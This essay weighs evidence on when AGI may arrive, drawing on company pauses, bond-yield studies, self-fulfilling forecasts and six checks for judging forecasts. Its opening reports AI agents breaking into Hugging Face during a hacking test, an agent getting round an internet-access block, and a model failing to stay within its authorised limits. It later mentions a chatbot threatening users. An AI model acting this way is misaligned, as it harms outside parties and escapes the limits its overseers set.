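Pausing sets a company back more than talking does, because its rivals keep working. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got round a block on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

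OpenAI may have given up time and revenue because it was frightened by how powerful its systems had become. A more cynical explanation is that it had little choice, because a US senator had opened an investigation into the break-in and releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would invite lawsuits. Any software company might delay a product that didn't follow instructions.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither is much evidence of when AGI will arrive. OpenAI paused because it had trouble controlling its agents, and agents can be hard to control without matching people at most work. The incidents are better evidence of what the agents can do, because we can learn from them without guessing at OpenAI's motives. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

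Companies gave up much less by calling for a slowdown than they did by pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. He committed Anthropic only to the first of these. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

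Amodei may still have meant what he wrote, because a company that slows down alone mostly just loses its lead to others. A binding promise to stop under stated conditions would be more convincing. Anthropic had pledged to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but according to Semafor, it weakened that pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

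### What bond prices imply

Investors in government bonds make money by being right about the economy, and few of them gain from persuading the public that AGI is near. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, can therefore help to forecast AI. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. If people expect to be dead in twenty years, they also have less reason to save. A standard formula combines the two effects:

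*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *m*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction.

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. Share prices are harder to interpret. AI that makes companies richer could raise them, AI that might kill everyone would lower them, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

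When Chow and colleagues first published the argument online, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly mistaken. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used similar reasoning to support their forecast of a less than 1% chance by 2043.

Low rates rule out less than this suggests. Suppose that *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, so that the real interest rate is 3%. Suppose also that transformative AI will arrive in exactly ten years or not at all, and that it would raise growth to 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use. The yearly rate on a 30-year bond then depends on how likely investors think the AI is:

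| Chance investors give to transformative AI in ten years | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of transformative AI soon hardly changes the interest rate, because investors value a bond mainly for what it pays in futures where AI hasn't made them rich. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident it will come soon, but not that they think it very unlikely.

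The theory behind the formula is also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth that brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades to life, might make people save more to afford them. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because their savings will matter only if humanity survives. And an investor who is sure that AGI is coming can't easily correct the market alone, because a bet on higher rates pays off only if other investors change their minds before any extinction happens.

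Economists' models differ even on whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025) found that expecting it could push rates up well before it arrives. A later model of his, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households, and in it growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

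Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how bond yields, the returns investors receive on bonds, respond to AI news. The latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if these releases taught investors that AGI was closer. Instead, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

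Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for AGI had moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell mainly around releases where the date had moved earlier. This result didn't depend on any one, two or three releases, and it held when they allowed for other economic news. An earlier version of the study had found a similar fall using only releases from 2023 and 2024.

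In the simplest model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, on the first interpretation, an average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Thirty such releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the model is missing something.

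Other explanations for the fall in yields are compatible with optimism about AI. AI might enrich people who save a large share of their income, who would then buy more bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, see the fall as a puzzle that need not be bad news for AI. In work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Kung and his colleagues suggest that AI could make government debt safer by improving the government's finances. But the economist Dan Björkegren finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control and rose when developers released models that anyone could download.

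Bond investors seem to react to AI, but their reaction can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The argument that low yields prove AGI is far off relies on a theory that yields rise when investors expect AGI soon, yet yields fell when new models appeared.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast can also change what it predicts. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy and gave the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads depositors to withdraw their money. Gordon Moore called his law about computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. In 1994 the American chip industry published a shared plan that took Moore's law as its baseline, so the makers of machines, materials and chips could all prepare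 for the same date.

Sociologists who study expectations have found this pattern in other technologies. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement. Once funders and engineers accept that something is possible, anyone who doesn't work towards it seems to be neglecting an opportunity. A forecast such as "AGI by 2028" can have this effect, leading investors to pay for data centres, researchers to choose the field, and rival companies and governments to feel that they must keep up.

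An executive's self-serving forecast can bring AGI closer by attracting investment, but this doesn't make the forecast better evidence. If it helps a company raise $100 billion, listeners should take the money into account, since it would speed up research just as much if the executive had lied to get it. But they shouldn't treat the investment as separate confirmation of the forecast, because the forecast helped attract it.

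Believing a forecast can't make it come true if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason. Fear of a Japanese lead helped persuade Britain and the United States to start large programmes of their own, but the Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the machines people had hoped for. Belief can also delay what was forecast. If enough people believe that dangerous AI is two years away, governments may restrict it and so delay its arrival.

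### Six checks

A reader can check a new forecast's definition, date and probability, the speaker's stake and past record, and whether outsiders can verify anything. The table applies these checks to two forecasts made in 2026.

| Check | Elon Musk, August | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI can do "anything digital" | AI can automate all white-collar work |
| Date | End of 2027 | Before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
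| Probability | None given | 35% to 65%, depending on the member |
| Stake | Runs a company that sells AI | Reputation and donations |
| Past record | Two deadlines missed in 2025 | Progress in 2025 at about 65% to 75% of the predicted pace |
| What outsiders can check | The outcome | The model, its inputs and the outcome |

The two forecasts sound alike and have almost the same deadline, but the AI Futures Project's is much more useful because its probabilities show how much a miss should count against each member. That forecast could still be wrong, and the project's better answers are no reason to accept its numbers without examining the argument.

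Sceptics should face the same checks. "Not in my lifetime", for example, has no probability, and its date depends on the speaker's age.

Finding a speaker's stake can take some effort. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes an article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments regulate AI. Five of that article's 17 authors, including a vice-president for AI research at Meta and the founders of several AI companies, had business ties that it didn't disclose. Casper and colleagues compare such calls to those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which asked for more research in order to delay regulation.

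Anthropic likewise had a reason to play down its progress in its August risk report, so companies don't always have an interest in exaggerating. A reader should ask who the audience was and what the speaker would have told them if AGI were thirty years away. If the speaker would have said the same thing, the reader can ignore the statement but should still check any measurements that came with it.

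Outside verification is the most useful check, but it is the hardest to get because companies choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues note that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave outsiders much more information, despite its redactions. It deserves more weight than a company's own claims, but less than a measurement that anyone can repeat.
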